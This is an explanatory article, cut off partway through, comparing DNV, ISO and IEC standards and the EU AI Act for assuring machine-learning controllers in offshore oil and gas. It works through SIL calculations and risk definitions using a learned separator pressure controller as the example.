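# Standards for assuring AI and machine learning in safety-critical industry: DNV, ISO and IEC compared

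## What assurance means and who writes the rules

In shipping, offshore oil and gas, pipelines, power supply and chemical processing, a fault in a control system can kill people or pollute the sea. Companies in these industries now use machine learning, meaning software that derives its behaviour from data, to plan maintenance, advise operators and in some places run equipment. They must show that the equipment stays safe with machine learning in use. Three organisations have published documents on how to do this: DNV, a Norwegian company that sets technical rules for ships and offshore units, and two international standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

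In a typical case, the national oil company ADNOC in 2024 put ten offshore wells at the Nasr field, 130 km northwest of Abu Dhabi, under RoboWell, a system that operates wells autonomously and adjusts them as conditions change, according to JPT's *ADNOC Deploys AIQ's RoboWell for Offshore Operations*. ADNOC planned to extend it to more than 300 wells. RoboWell had started a year earlier on onshore gas-lifted wells, in which injected gas lightens the oil so that it rises. World Oil's *Halliburton, AIQ, ADNOC launch AI-enabled autonomous well control solution to maximize production* (2023) describes it as reacting to live data to raise production while staying within set operating conditions and safety parameters. AIQ, the developer, says it raises operating efficiency by up to 5%.

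An approver, who may be the operator's own safety engineer, a regulator or a surveyor from DNV, needs grounds to believe that the controller will not drive a well into a dangerous state, even in conditions that nobody has recorded yet. The approver also needs to know what will prevent an accident if it does. More approvers are facing these questions as the technology spreads. In Oilfield Technology's *Aramco and Yokogawa achieve a major milestone*, the Japanese control company Yokogawa announces controllers at a Saudi gas facility that learned by trial and reward. Yokogawa describes such controllers as able to handle, "to a certain extent", situations they have not met before, and an approver needs to know what that extent is.

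### Assurance and two ideas of risk

Assurance is the engineers' term for a good answer to the approver's question. Hafver (2025), in *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI* (a framework for the safe use and quality assurance of AI), follows the standard ISO 15026-1 in defining it as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". The claim must be specific enough that it could turn out to be false. An approver can use the claim "no command from RoboWell can raise the pressure in a well above its design limit", but not "RoboWell performs well". An argument connects the claim to evidence, such as test results, and states its assumptions so that someone who did not build the system can check each step.

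Under this definition, a claim can assert properties other than safety. Hafver, who leads a research team on new assurance methods at DNV, gives "secure", "sustainable" and "fair" as examples. This breadth comes from DNV's idea of risk, which Hafver takes from ISO 31000, a general standard on risk management. There, risk is the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and an objective can be anything that an organisation or its stakeholders want. Engineers who work with IEC 61508, the IEC's basic standard for safety-related control equipment, define risk more narrowly, as the probability of harm combined with its severity, where harm is injury or damage to health, property or the environment.

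ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions, gives both definitions of risk but then uses only the narrower one. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces the report unchanged. DNV and IEC define safety in the same words, as freedom from risk which is not tolerable, but a leak of personal data could count against safety under the broader definition of risk and not under the narrower one. Two approvers can therefore agree that a system must be safe and still expect different evidence.

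### Safety functions and how they fail

On a platform, a vessel separates oil from gas while a control system holds the pressure steady. If the pressure still climbs towards the limit, a separate system with its own sensor, logic unit and valve shuts off the inflow. Closing that valve is a safety function, which is a function that brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a specific hazard arises. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on safety-related systems and other risk reduction measures working correctly. Thicker steel would also make the vessel safer, but it falls outside functional safety. ISO/IEC TR 5469 ranks inherently safe design first among ways to reduce risk, followed by guards and protective devices, then information for users. Functional safety belongs with the protective devices.

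According to published descriptions, RoboWell is a control system, and the shutdown equipment behind it performs the safety functions. This distinction matters a great deal in practice. *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024), a DNV report for the Norwegian offshore safety regulator Havtil, notes that the petroleum industry imposes strict integrity requirements only on independent barriers, which are measures that stop a failure from becoming an accident whatever the controller does. Suppliers of ordinary control functions are fairly free to choose their own approach.

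A safety function can fail because a part breaks, which engineers call a random hardware failure. Nobody can predict when a particular spring will snap, but the failure rate over thousands of similar springs is fairly steady. A safety function can also fail because someone made a mistake, which is called a systematic failure. If a designer chose a valve for the wrong pressure, that valve and every other valve made from the same drawing will fail whenever that pressure occurs. A systematic failure follows from a definite cause, and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation can remove it.

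IEC 61508 grades the reliability of a safety function by four safety integrity levels (SIL), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. The measure depends on how often the function has to act. For a function that acts no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown that may not be needed for years, the standard uses the probability that it fails when called on. For a function that acts more often or continuously, it uses the number of dangerous failures per hour. Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, gives this dividing line of once a year, and its figures agree with those of another supplier, PR electronics.

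| Level | Low demand: average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour | Most failures allowed in continuous use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | one in about 11 years |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | one in about 110 years |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | one in about 1,100 years |
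| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | one in about 11,000 years |

The risk reduction factor is the factor by which the function reduces the frequency of the dangerous event, so it equals one divided by the probability of failure. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level* shows how to calculate the target for a low-demand function by dividing the tolerable hazard rate by the demand rate. If the pressure in the vessel runs away once in five years and the operator will tolerate a rupture once in a thousand years, the required probability of failure is 0.001 / 0.2 = 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 band and gives a risk reduction factor of 200.

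Whether the shutdown valve meets that target depends on its failure rate and how often it is tested. If hidden dangerous failures arise at a constant rate λ, and a full test every T hours finds and repairs them, the chance that the valve has already failed rises from zero just after a test to about λT just before the next, with an average of about λT/2. With one such failure per million hours, a yearly test gives an average of 0.0044, which meets the target. A test every two years gives 0.0088, which misses the target but is still within the SIL 2 band. A full calculation also includes the sensor and the logic unit. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), training material from a British industry group, works through a typical example from the process industry, including the effects of imperfect tests and of causes that disable several parts at once.

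### Why nobody calculates the failure rate of software

These calculations depend on the failure rate λ, which comes from the wear of physical parts. Software does not wear out. Its failures are all systematic, because any fault is present in every copy and stays hidden until a particular combination of inputs triggers it.

Markussen and colleagues explain why trying to estimate how often the wrong inputs will occur does not work. There is no agreed method for calculating the probability that a program contains serious weaknesses, or that the inputs which expose them will occur in operation. The possible combinations and sequences of inputs are usually far too many to test, and feedback inside the program makes the number of paths through it practically infinite. Passing every test therefore cannot prove that no fault remains. A good operating record helps less than people tend to think,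 because a sequence of inputs that has not occurred in ten years may still occur.

Safety standards avoid the difficulty by controlling how people make the software. The contents of the draft third edition of the software part of IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), list the work in order: a specification of the safety requirements, a plan for validating them, design, code, tests of single modules, integration tests, validation, and controlled procedures for later modification. An annex gives guidance on choosing techniques and measures. The requirements become stricter as the SIL rises, and they also cover operating systems and communication protocols. If the developer meets them, the standard treats the probability of a dangerous software failure as negligible compared with the calculated probability of hardware failure.

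Markussen and colleagues concede that this simplification is open to criticism and defend it only "in the absence of something better". When a supplier claims SIL 3 for a programmable safety system, the probability behind the claim describes only the hardware. For the software, the claim rests on a record of disciplined work, and IEC 61508 uses the term systematic capability for the confidence that such work earns. Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3* lists a clearer separation between the required SIL and the achieved systematic capability among the changes planned for the third edition, which suggests that users have been confusing the two.

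### Written behaviour and learned behaviour

Control of the process works because each step can be traced to the one before it. Somebody identifies a hazard and writes a requirement to address it. A programmer turns the requirement into code, and a tester checks the code against the requirement. For example, "Close the inlet valve above 80 bar" might take a single line, and a tester can try it at 79, 80 and 81 bar.

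Requirements cannot be traced in the same way for a learned component, which is software whose behaviour comes from training on data. ISO/IEC TR 5469 explains that the choice of training data and the formula that scores errors during training take the place of the specification. This leaves no individual statements to trace to parts of the program. If the data contain few cases of high pressure, no document will show that the 80-bar rule is missing, because there was never a list of requirements.

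In conventional software, engineers usually keep the measures against different hazards separate so that they can check each one on its own. This is harder in a neural network, a model whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers adjusted during training, because extra training data meant to address one hazard can change the response to others. Neural networks are also harder to test. The structure of a conventional program roughly follows the structure of the problem, so exercising every branch is a meaningful test. A trained network's structure has no such correspondence, and many established testing techniques become inefficient or useless.

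Existing rules can still cover part of a machine learning system. ISO/IEC TR 5469 separates the model, which computes an output, from the parameters, which are the numbers that training produces. Ordinary software implements the model, so those rules can cover it. An engineer can also quickly inspect simple learned parameters, such as those of a straight line fitted to pump data, and approve them as ordinary engineering knowledge. The serious difficulty is with parameters too complex for anyone to understand, as those of neural networks usually are.

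A trained network's errors are systematic by IEC's definition, because the network normally gives the same output for the same input. They look random only because nobody can predict which inputs will produce them. Developers routinely report that a model is right in, say, 99% of cases, but the remaining 1% can't simply be read as a failure probability. The figure holds for inputs that resemble the test data, and the inputs from a well or a ship may stop resembling it. ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes the extension of statistical reasoning from hardware to AI as relatively novel, and IEC 61508 offers no established way to derive a SIL from an accuracy score.

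Markussen and colleagues see AI as less of a departure from earlier software than ISO/IEC TR 5469 does. They argue that software has always produced unwanted states that nobody foresaw, and that in many cases AI makes the problem worse without changing its nature, so the existing remedies still apply. The two positions are compatible if one considers where the learned component sits. The DNV report deals mostly with controllers and advisory tools that have independent protection behind them. That protection can work without anybody understanding the controller, provided that it detects the danger by its own means. ISO/IEC TR 5469 also deals with AI inside the safety function itself, where the old safety argument depended on the specification and nothing of equal standing has replaced it.

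A further difference is that an AI component can change after certification, but only if it goes on learning in service. DNV overstated this difference when it launched its recommended practices for industrial AI in 2023. It wrote that AI-enabled systems "change within milliseconds", so that each new data point could invalidate a certificate that normally runs for three to five years. Most developers can freeze a model after training, and ISO/IEC TR 5469 accepts learning during operation only where the AI has no effect on the safety function. A frozen model still has a problem when the plant around it changes, but that happens more slowly, and operators can watch for it.

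### The bodies behind the documents

ISO and IEC work through committees of experts. Both organisations' members are national standards bodies, which comment and vote on drafts. IEC covers electrical and electronic technology, and ISO covers nearly everything else. Computing falls under both, so they run a joint technical committee for it, JTC 1, whose subcommittee SC 42 handles artificial intelligence. ISO tasks SC 42 with leading the joint programme of AI standards and guiding other ISO and IEC committees that develop AI applications.

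Functional safety standards come from a different body, IEC subcommittee SC 65A, which prepares standards on general aspects of industrial measurement and control systems. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* describes SC 65A as having a safety pilot function, meaning that it writes the functional safety standards for electrical and programmable equipment. These include IEC 61508 and its counterpart for process plants, IEC 61511. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) describes IEC 61508 as a basic standard for every kind of industry, which is why its vocabulary appears in documents about robots and trains as well as refineries.

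The knowledge needed to assure a learned controller was thus split between two committees with separate traditions. SC 42 and the team that maintains IEC 61508 worked in liaison on ISO/IEC TR 5469, and the two subcommittees have since set up a joint working group, which the German institute DIN lists as "Functional safety and AI systems". The British standards body BSI presents the mix of AI and safety specialists as a strength of the specification that the group is now writing. Experts from both fields working together should catch errors that either side would miss, though reaching agreement takes time. The second edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and The 61508 Association expects the third in early 2027.

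DNV is a company with about 15,000 employees. As a classification society, it writes technical rules for ships and offshore units and checks that owners meet them. It also certifies products, projects and management systems, and advises operators and regulators, as in the report for Havtil. It can publish a document without waiting for national members to vote, and it sells services based on the documents it publishes.

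### What the rank of a document means

Abbreviations in these documents' titles, such as TR, TS or RP, show the level of agreement behind a document and whether it can contain requirements. The table uses ISO's explanations for the international ranks and DNV's for most of the DNV ranks.

| Rank | Publisher | Content |
|---|---|---|
| International standard | ISO, IEC | Agreed rules, guidelines or characteristics |
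| Technical specification (TS) | ISO, IEC | Text on a subject still in development, or on which members cannot yet agree a full standard |
| Technical report (TR) | ISO, IEC | Information, such as survey results or the state of the art, without requirements |
| Publicly available specification (PAS) | ISO, IEC | A quick agreed text for an urgent need, with a life of at most six years |
| Class rule | DNV | Requirements that a ship or offshore unit must meet to hold DNV class |
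| Standard (ST) | DNV | Technical provisions and acceptance criteria |
| Recommended practice (RP) | DNV | Sound engineering practice and guidance |
| Service specification (SE) | DNV | Procedures for DNV's own classification, certification and advisory work |

DNV's recommended practice on AI, DNV-RP-0671, does not quite fit DNV's own description of such documents. DNV says its recommended practices provide proven technology and sound engineering practice, but Hafver counts limited experience and knowledge among the main challenges of assuring AI. DNV introduces DNV-RP-0671 as a governance framework, and it sets out how to organise assurance work in a field where little is proven so far.

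None of these documents is law by itself. A class rule binds an owner who wants DNV class, and DNV revises its rules on a regular cycle. It published 119 documents in the July 2025 edition after a hearing, and that edition took effect on 1 January 2026. A recommended practice binds a company that accepts it in a contract. An international standard gains force when a law, a regulator or a customer refers to it. National adoption can make a document's status less clear. India issued ISO/IEC TR 5469 unchanged as an Indian Standard, but the document still contains no requirements.

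A document of lower rank can also carry considerable weight if a regulator refers to it. Havtil's regulations mostly state what a company must achieve, and the accompanying guidelines name documents it can use to do so. For new technology, the guidelines name DNV-RP-A203, a recommended practice on technology qualification. Markussen and colleagues report that most companies follow the named documents, because those that do not must demonstrate that their own approach is at least as good. DNV-RP-A203 mainly addresses physical components and offers little guidance on software. When Markussen and colleagues wrote in December 2024, no standard or guideline dealt specifically with the safe use of AI in the petroleum industry, so each operator had to assemble its own set of documents and justify the choice.

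## Choosing the documents that apply

Choosing the documents starts with the installation, because the same controller can come under different documents in different places. For example, the owner of a Norwegian platform that exports gas to the EU wants a learned controller to hold the pressure in a separator, the vessel that separates gas from oil, and will keep the existing shutdown system in place behind it. The project team has to find out which documents are mandatory and which of the others are worth the effort of following.

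The team can test whether a document applies by asking who could object if it were left out. A court or public authority can object if the document is law. A safety regulator that names a standard in its guidelines may accept a substitute if the team shows that it is as good. A customer or classification society can insist on any document that the contract or class rules cite. If nobody could object, the document is optional, and the team should use it only to cover something that the binding documents leave out.

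### The documents side by side

The table compares the main candidates as of early December 2026. The "Object" column matters most, because evidence about one kind of object does not apply to another.

| Document | Publisher and rank | Year and status | Object | Sets requirements? | Certification? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989, AI concepts and terms | ISO and IEC, international standard | Published 2022 | None (vocabulary) | No, definitions | No |
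| ISO/IEC 23894, AI risk management | ISO and IEC, international standard | Published 2023 | Organisation | No, guidance | No |
| ISO/IEC 5338, AI life cycle processes | ISO and IEC, international standard | Published 2023 | Life cycle | Mainly guidance on processes | Not its purpose |
| ISO/IEC 42001, AI management system | ISO and IEC, international standard | Published 2023 | Organisation | Yes | Yes |
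| ISO/IEC TR 5469, functional safety and AI | ISO and IEC, technical report | Published January 2024 | Component and the safety function around it | No | No |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440, successor work in three parts | ISO and IEC, technical specification | In development | Component and the safety function around it | Part 1 will | Not yet |
| IEC 61508, functional safety | IEC, international standard | 2010 edition valid; vote on third edition closed November 2026 | Safety-related system and its components | Yes | Yes, by independent bodies |
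| IEC 61511, functional safety in process plants | IEC, international standard | Set of all parts dated June 2026 | Complete safety system of a plant | Yes | Usually an assessment of each plant |
| DNV-RP-0671, AI-enabled systems | DNV, recommended practice | Published 2023 | System | For those who adopt it | By agreement |
| DNV-RP-0665, machine learning | DNV, recommended practice | Published 2023 | Component and data | For those who adopt it | By agreement |
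| The other seven practices in DNV's 2023 suite | DNV, recommended practices | New or updated 2023 | Data, sensors, algorithms, digital twins | For those who adopt them | By agreement |

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company manages its AI work, so an approver cannot conclude from it that a particular pressure controller is safe. A certificate under IEC 61508 usually covers a component, such as a logic unit, and somebody still has to assess the plant that uses it, which is the purpose of IEC 61511. According to Markussen and colleagues, this process-industry standard is written for systems whose components already meet IEC 61508, so it can deal with the system as a whole.

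IEC does not certify anything itself. In its draft of the new definitions for IEC 61508, IEC (2025) leaves certification to independent bodies and takes no responsibility for their work, so the team should check who issued a certificate and for what scope. The team should also check the edition date of each part. The June 2026 date on the complete set of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2026) applies to the set, while a contract that cites one part refers to the edition of that part.

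DNV's nine recommended practices, published together in October 2023, cover what DNV calls the building blocks of industrial AI: data, sensors, algorithms and digital twins (computer models that follow the state of a real asset). All nine use evidence and modular claims. The sensor maker can support claims about the sensors, the developer can support claims about the model, and whoever assembles the system has to show how the claims depend on each other. This suits a platform, where several companies supply the parts and none sees the whole system. DNV also wants the team to map the people affected and their conflicting interests, and to repeat the assurance at least as often as the system changes.

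### The third edition of IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the document in the table most likely to change during a project that starts now. The 2010 edition, which is still the valid one, lists AI as a technique for correcting faults and recommends against it from SIL 2 upwards. Voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and Genorma, a service that tracks standards projects, still lists it as in development. The 61508 Association's forecast of publication in early 2027 therefore looks realistic.

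The new edition will add little on AI. Part 1, the general requirements, will clarify the scope and refer to outside guidance. IEC (2026) lists three "software technology classes" among the new definitions in Part 4 and relates them to AI. These match the technology classes of ISO/IEC TR 5469, which grade techniques by how far existing safety standards can cover them.

Part 3, on software, will have a separate annex of guidance on "data driven systems", according to IEC (2026). In the 2010 edition, that phrase refers to software that engineers adapt to a plant through configuration data, such as a table of settings, so the annex may not cover machine learning. Two other changes in Part 3 could affect learned components more, although neither mentions them. IEC has added requirements on regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after a change, and retraining a model is plainly a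 change. It has also added requirements for off-line support tools, the programs that developers use to produce safety software, which seem to include programs that train models.

According to the scope given in *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, BSI's consultation page for the 2025 draft, Part 1 applies on its own to class I algorithms and in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440 to class II algorithms. The scope does not mention class III, which covers techniques that existing standards cannot handle even with added methods. A note adds that teams can apply the idea of a SIL to the hardware that runs an algorithm of any class. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise SIL-rated hardware for a neural network even if nobody has shown that the network itself is fit for a safety function.

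The draft scope of the software part is less clear. The scope sentence in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3* applies the standard to class I, then names classes II and III after a semicolon, with no verb to show whether they are included. The committee may have fixed this before the final vote. Until the final text is published, a team with a class III component would be unwise to assume that the standard covers it.

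The reference to TS 22440 also creates a timing problem. According to DIN, Part 1 of that specification will contain requirements for use together with functional safety standards. ISO/IEC registered the project in May 2024. Part 3, which will contain examples of application, was still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project record. If IEC publishes its third edition first, the rules for class II algorithms will depend on an unfinished document. TR 5469, which ISO/IEC (2024) published on 8 January 2024, would then remain the best text to work from. The team would need the approver's written agreement and some money set aside for rework when the specification appears.

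### Where the documents overlap and what they leave out

Several of these documents require similar work under different names. ISO/IEC 5338 covers an AI system from inception to decommissioning, and IEC 61508 does the same for a safety-related system. Two separate plans would soon contradict each other. For anything that touches a safety function, it is easier to keep the phases of IEC 61508 as the main plan, because the approver will look for them, and to add the AI tasks of ISO/IEC 5338 where they fall. Data preparation, for example, has no natural place in a plan written for conventional software.

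Data requirements overlap less neatly. ISO/IEC 42001 makes the organisation responsible for managing the data behind its AI systems, while DNV-RP-0665 concerns the data behind one particular component. A company can have a good data procedure and still train a pressure controller on records with hardly any high pressures. ISO/IEC 42001 can help the team show that someone was responsible for checking the records, but the team has to examine the data for evidence that the records are adequate.

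The standards also use some of the same terms differently. In ISO/IEC 22989, validation data are the data developers use to compare candidate models before choosing one. In IEC 61508, validation means confirming that a finished system meets its safety requirements. A supplier who reports that validation is complete may therefore mean that the team has picked a model, while the platform's safety engineer understands that the system is ready for approval. A project glossary that gives the source of each term takes little effort and prevents this kind of misunderstanding.

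The most serious gap concerns learned components inside safety functions. IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 set requirements for such functions but were written for conventional equipment. TR 5469 covers AI in safety functions but sets no requirements, and TS 22440 is unfinished. A team that wants to put a neural network into the shutdown system therefore has no complete published standard to follow.

Companies also have few requirements to follow where the safety demands are low. The draft third edition excludes a system that can keep the risk tolerable on its own with less integrity than SIL 1. Markussen and colleagues consider the loose requirements for verifying ordinary control software an even greater problem in advisory systems. They expect the petroleum industry to use AI first to write documents and program code, in the short term also in advisory tools, and only in the longer term in control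 functions. The early uses will thus be those for which the binding documents require least. A company can apply DNV-RP-0671 to an advisory tool, but it has to only if a customer insists.

IEC 61508 requires the team to consider malicious acts when analysing hazards and risks, but it sets no requirements for defending against them. For those requirements, BSI refers to the IEC 62443 series on the security of industrial control systems. The platform team will need that series if anyone can reach the learned controller through a network, whatever the team decides about the AI documents.

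### What goes wrong when a team mixes two meanings of risk

Of the areas where the documents overlap, risk management can do the most damage because they define risk differently. IEC 61508 considers only harm, so the team can express a risk as, for example, one rupture in a thousand years. ISO/IEC 23894 applies the broader approach of ISO 31000 to AI, in which risk can involve good or bad effects on any objective. An organisation may even take on more risk to pursue an opportunity, which makes sense for an investment but has no counterpart in calculating a SIL.

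The separator from the previous section shows how an error can arise. With one runaway every five years and a tolerable rate of one rupture every thousand years, the shutdown function's probability of failure on demand could be at most 0.005. A valve tested yearly met that limit, at 0.0044.

Now suppose the learned controller raises production by 5% but lets the pressure run away twice as often, at 0.4 times a year. In a risk register of the ISO 31000 kind, the extra income may outweigh the extra upsets, so the project can count as an overall improvement. Under IEC 61508 the income is irrelevant. The required probability of failure falls to 0.001 / 0.4 = 0.0025, and the valve that passed before no longer meets it. Testing the valve every six months would lower its average probability of failure to about 0.0022, which meets the target. But nobody will order the extra tests if the upsets have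 already been offset against the income in the risk register.

A related mistake is to derive a failure probability from a risk score. Many companies rate each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for consequence, counting money and reputation as well as injuries as consequences, and multiply the two ratings. A score of 12 may help a manager decide what to discuss first, but it no longer contains the frequency of harm needed to derive a probability.

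A team that considers only harm can overlook interruptions to production. If the learned controller keeps shutting the platform down unnecessarily, each shutdown is safe for the crew and may not appear in the hazard analysis. Yet Norway is the EU's most important gas supplier, and customers depend on steady delivery. Markussen and colleagues point out that Havtil's regulations cover such interruptions only to a limited extent, so the threshold for using AI is lower in systems that matter only for production. The draft of IEC 61508 allows companies to use the standard for protecting equipment or products, but they must choose to do so and set a target for it.

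The team can keep a single register if it records harm to people and the environment separately, as a frequency and a severity, and does not allow benefits to offset it. The team should use only that entry to set the SIL. Other objectives, such as steady supply or crew privacy, can stay in the register with their own limits.

In its memorandum on risk management, Havtil warns that an organisation may dismiss an event as improbable when the probability comes from weak assumptions, and it tells companies to search actively for surprises. This advice applies under either definition. For a learned controller, the probability of a wrong output in unfamiliar conditions will often be the least well-supported number in the risk register.

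### When the EU AI Act treats a component as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, is the only text in this area that can impose duties by itself. Its strictest rules for industry apply to "high-risk" systems. Companies that develop or operate such a system must manage its risks and quality, and meet requirements on testing, performance, data and documentation before using it.

A system can become high-risk through the product that contains it. This happens when the AI is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU product laws, or is itself such a product, provided that those laws also require a third party to assess the product before sale. One of these laws covers equipment for explosive atmospheres, which every gas platform uses. A learned component in a gas detector could therefore be high-risk if it serves as a safety component and the detector needs third-party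 assessment.

The Act also lists uses that are high-risk whatever the product, including AI as a safety component in the management and operation of critical infrastructure, such as the supply of gas, water, heating and electricity. The platform's pressure controller is more likely to be classed as high-risk by this route. The original definition of a safety component included anything whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property", which is much wider than the IEC 61508 definition of a safety function. Markussen and colleagues concluded in 2024 that a system able to interrupt gas deliveries would be high-risk if it used AI, even if it played no part in protecting the platform.

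That conclusion now needs more support because the European Union has amended the law through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, dated 8 July 2026 and commonly known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. A European Parliament summary describes a narrower definition, limited to AI systems likely to have a negative effect on the health and safety of people or property. *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, from SCL, a British society for technology law, explains that AI that merely assists users or optimises performance will not automatically count, provided that its failure creates no risk to health or safety.

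The platform team therefore has to work out what a failure could lead to. The controller is probably outside the definition if its errors can only reduce income, but the earlier reading may still hold if they could cut off heating gas in winter for people with no alternative. The team's harm analysis for IEC 61508 covers part of this question, but it has to extend beyond the platform to the people the pipeline supplies.

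Advisory tools may also be exempt, because a listed use is not high-risk if the system poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares an assessment. According to Markussen and colleagues, it is unclear whether advisory, planning and condition-monitoring systems qualify. The exemption also depends on the system's purpose. If an operator first uses a model to plan compressor maintenance and later connects it so that it can trip the compressor, the new purpose can make the system high-risk and therefore subject to all the duties.

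The amendment moves the requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the AI Act to the EU's Machinery Regulation, so guidance from 2024 that refers machine builders to the AI Act is out of date. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational safety in Europe, describes the regulation as the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. KAN, the German commission on safety and standardisation, reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the European Commission still has to write the health and safety requirements for high-risk AI in machines. For ships, the AI Act has from the start listed EU law on marine equipment among the sectoral laws that keep their own requirements.

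The amendment also postponed the duties. Rules for the listed uses, such as gas supply, will apply from 2 December 2027, and rules for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. A team that plans to start up its controller in 2027 should still gather the required evidence during development, because much of it concerns the choice of data and the tests done then and would be hard to reconstruct a year later.

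Norway belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA) but not to the EU. The amending regulation is marked "Text with EEA relevance", and such a law binds companies inside Norway once the EEA states have added it to their agreement and Norway has put it into national law. A Norwegian supplier that sells an AI system in the EU has to comply in any case. Markussen and colleagues advise operators of infrastructure critical to the EU's gas supply to prepare for the Act.

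### How far the European standards have got

The Act describes its requirements in general terms, and harmonised standards are meant to give companies the detail they need. These are European standards that the Commission has requested and whose references appear in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows one can presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, stresses that only harmonised standards bring this benefit.

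In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to produce the high-risk standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The Commission revised the request in June 2025. The Parliament's timeline gives the new deadline as August 2025, while a document from the Council of the EU gives August 2026, which is more plausible because August 2025 was only two months after the revision. CEN and CENELEC did not finish by either date, and the shortage of standards was one of the reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

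In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC shortened their procedure. National members and other interested parties still comment on a draft, but if the result is positive, the two bodies can skip the final formal vote. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (CEN-CENELEC, 2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. When they skip the vote, they leave any comments on the draft for the next version. A company that adopts one of these first editions should therefore expect a revision fairly soon, perhaps on the very points experts objected to.

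One standard has been published so far, EN 18286, which covers the quality management system that the Act requires of companies that provide high-risk AI. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July and oversold it with the words "This standard changes everything". Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) gives 14 October as the date of its entry into force as a harmonised standard. EN 18286 concerns the provider's organisation in every sector, and it gives the platform team no criteria for deciding whether a pressure controller is accurate or robust enough. The corresponding standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging are still to come.

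However, EN 18286 changes the value of some of the optional documents. ISO/IEC 42001 also covers how an organisation manages AI, but a certificate under it brings no presumption that a company complies with the AI Act. Nor does following DNV's recommended practices, which DNV presented as a practical interpretation of the Act in October 2023, nine months before the EU published the final text. These practices may well help a team produce the evidence the Act requires, but the team would still have to show that the evidence is sufficient for each requirement.

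How these standards are developed is in dispute. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, raised the matter with the Commission (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Standards that bring a presumption of compliance have much of the effect of law, so who writes them matters to companies and workers.

### How Havtil refers to standards without making them binding

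Havtil reaches a similar result through its guidelines. It has five binding sets of regulations. The Framework Regulations and the Management Regulations contain the general principles of risk reduction, and the other three govern activities, offshore facilities and onshore plants in more detail. The Facilities Regulations require, for instance, that no single fault lead to unacceptable consequences, and that a system enter or maintain a safe state if part of it fails. The platform's owner must meet these requirements whether the controller contains a neural network or ordinary code.

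The guidelines that accompany each set are not binding, but a company that follows a standard they recommend can normally assume that it meets the regulation, as Markussen and colleagues explain. For safety functions, the guidelines recommend IEC 61508 and IEC 61511. The platform team could propose something else for its shutdown system, but it would have to justify every departure from them and would gain very little.

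When DNV examined this arrangement for Havtil in December 2024, there was no specific AI standard to refer to. This does not make AI unlawful offshore, but it leaves each company to work out what the general requirements mean for a trained model. Markussen and colleagues recommend that the industry write joint guidelines, which would also save each operator from having to translate the AI Act into its own procedures. DNV sells services in this field and would be an obvious candidate to help write the guidelines, but the recommendation is sound because, without them, two operators could install the same controller on the basis of quite different evidence.

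The documents that have appeared or advanced since then, including EN 18286, the third edition of IEC 61508 and TS 22440, are general and do not fill the gap for petroleum. Because the guidelines are separate from the regulations, the platform team should check the current text of the guidelines when it finalizes its list of applicable documents and again before start-up.

Havtil's regulations apply to the pressure controller, and IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 apply to the shutdown system behind it. DNV-RP-A203, or an equally good method, also applies under the guidelines on new technology. The AI Act applies if the analysis of gas supply shows a danger to people. DNV-RP-0671 is the most useful optional addition because it covers the controller as part of a whole system, and DNV-RP-0665 can support it with evidence about the model. ISO/IEC 42001 makes more sense for a company with many AI projects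 than for a single platform.

An advisory tool for planning maintenance may need much less, as long as the team records why a wrong recommendation cannot lead to an accident. A network inside the shutdown function would need far more. Markussen and colleagues do not expect the industry to put one there soon, because so much proof would be required.

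## Classifying how the learned component is used

How much proof the platform team's pressure controller needs depends on what the controller can do to the shutdown system behind it and whether anybody knows how to check the technique it uses. Clause 6 of ISO/IEC TR 5469 grades the two separately, with a usage level from A1 to D for how close the AI is to a safety function and a technology class from I to III for how far existing safety standards can cover the technique.

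TR 5469 presents the classification scheme only as an example. But the technology classes already appear in the draft third edition of IEC 61508, so a team that classifies its component now will probably not waste the work.

### Six usage levels

Level A covers AI inside the safety-related system. At A1, the AI can make the decision itself. For example, a neural network could read the separator pressure and close the inlet valve. At A2, the AI cannot decide what the system does. TR 5469 gives diagnostics as an example, which on the platform could mean a model that warns when the shutdown valve is starting to stick.

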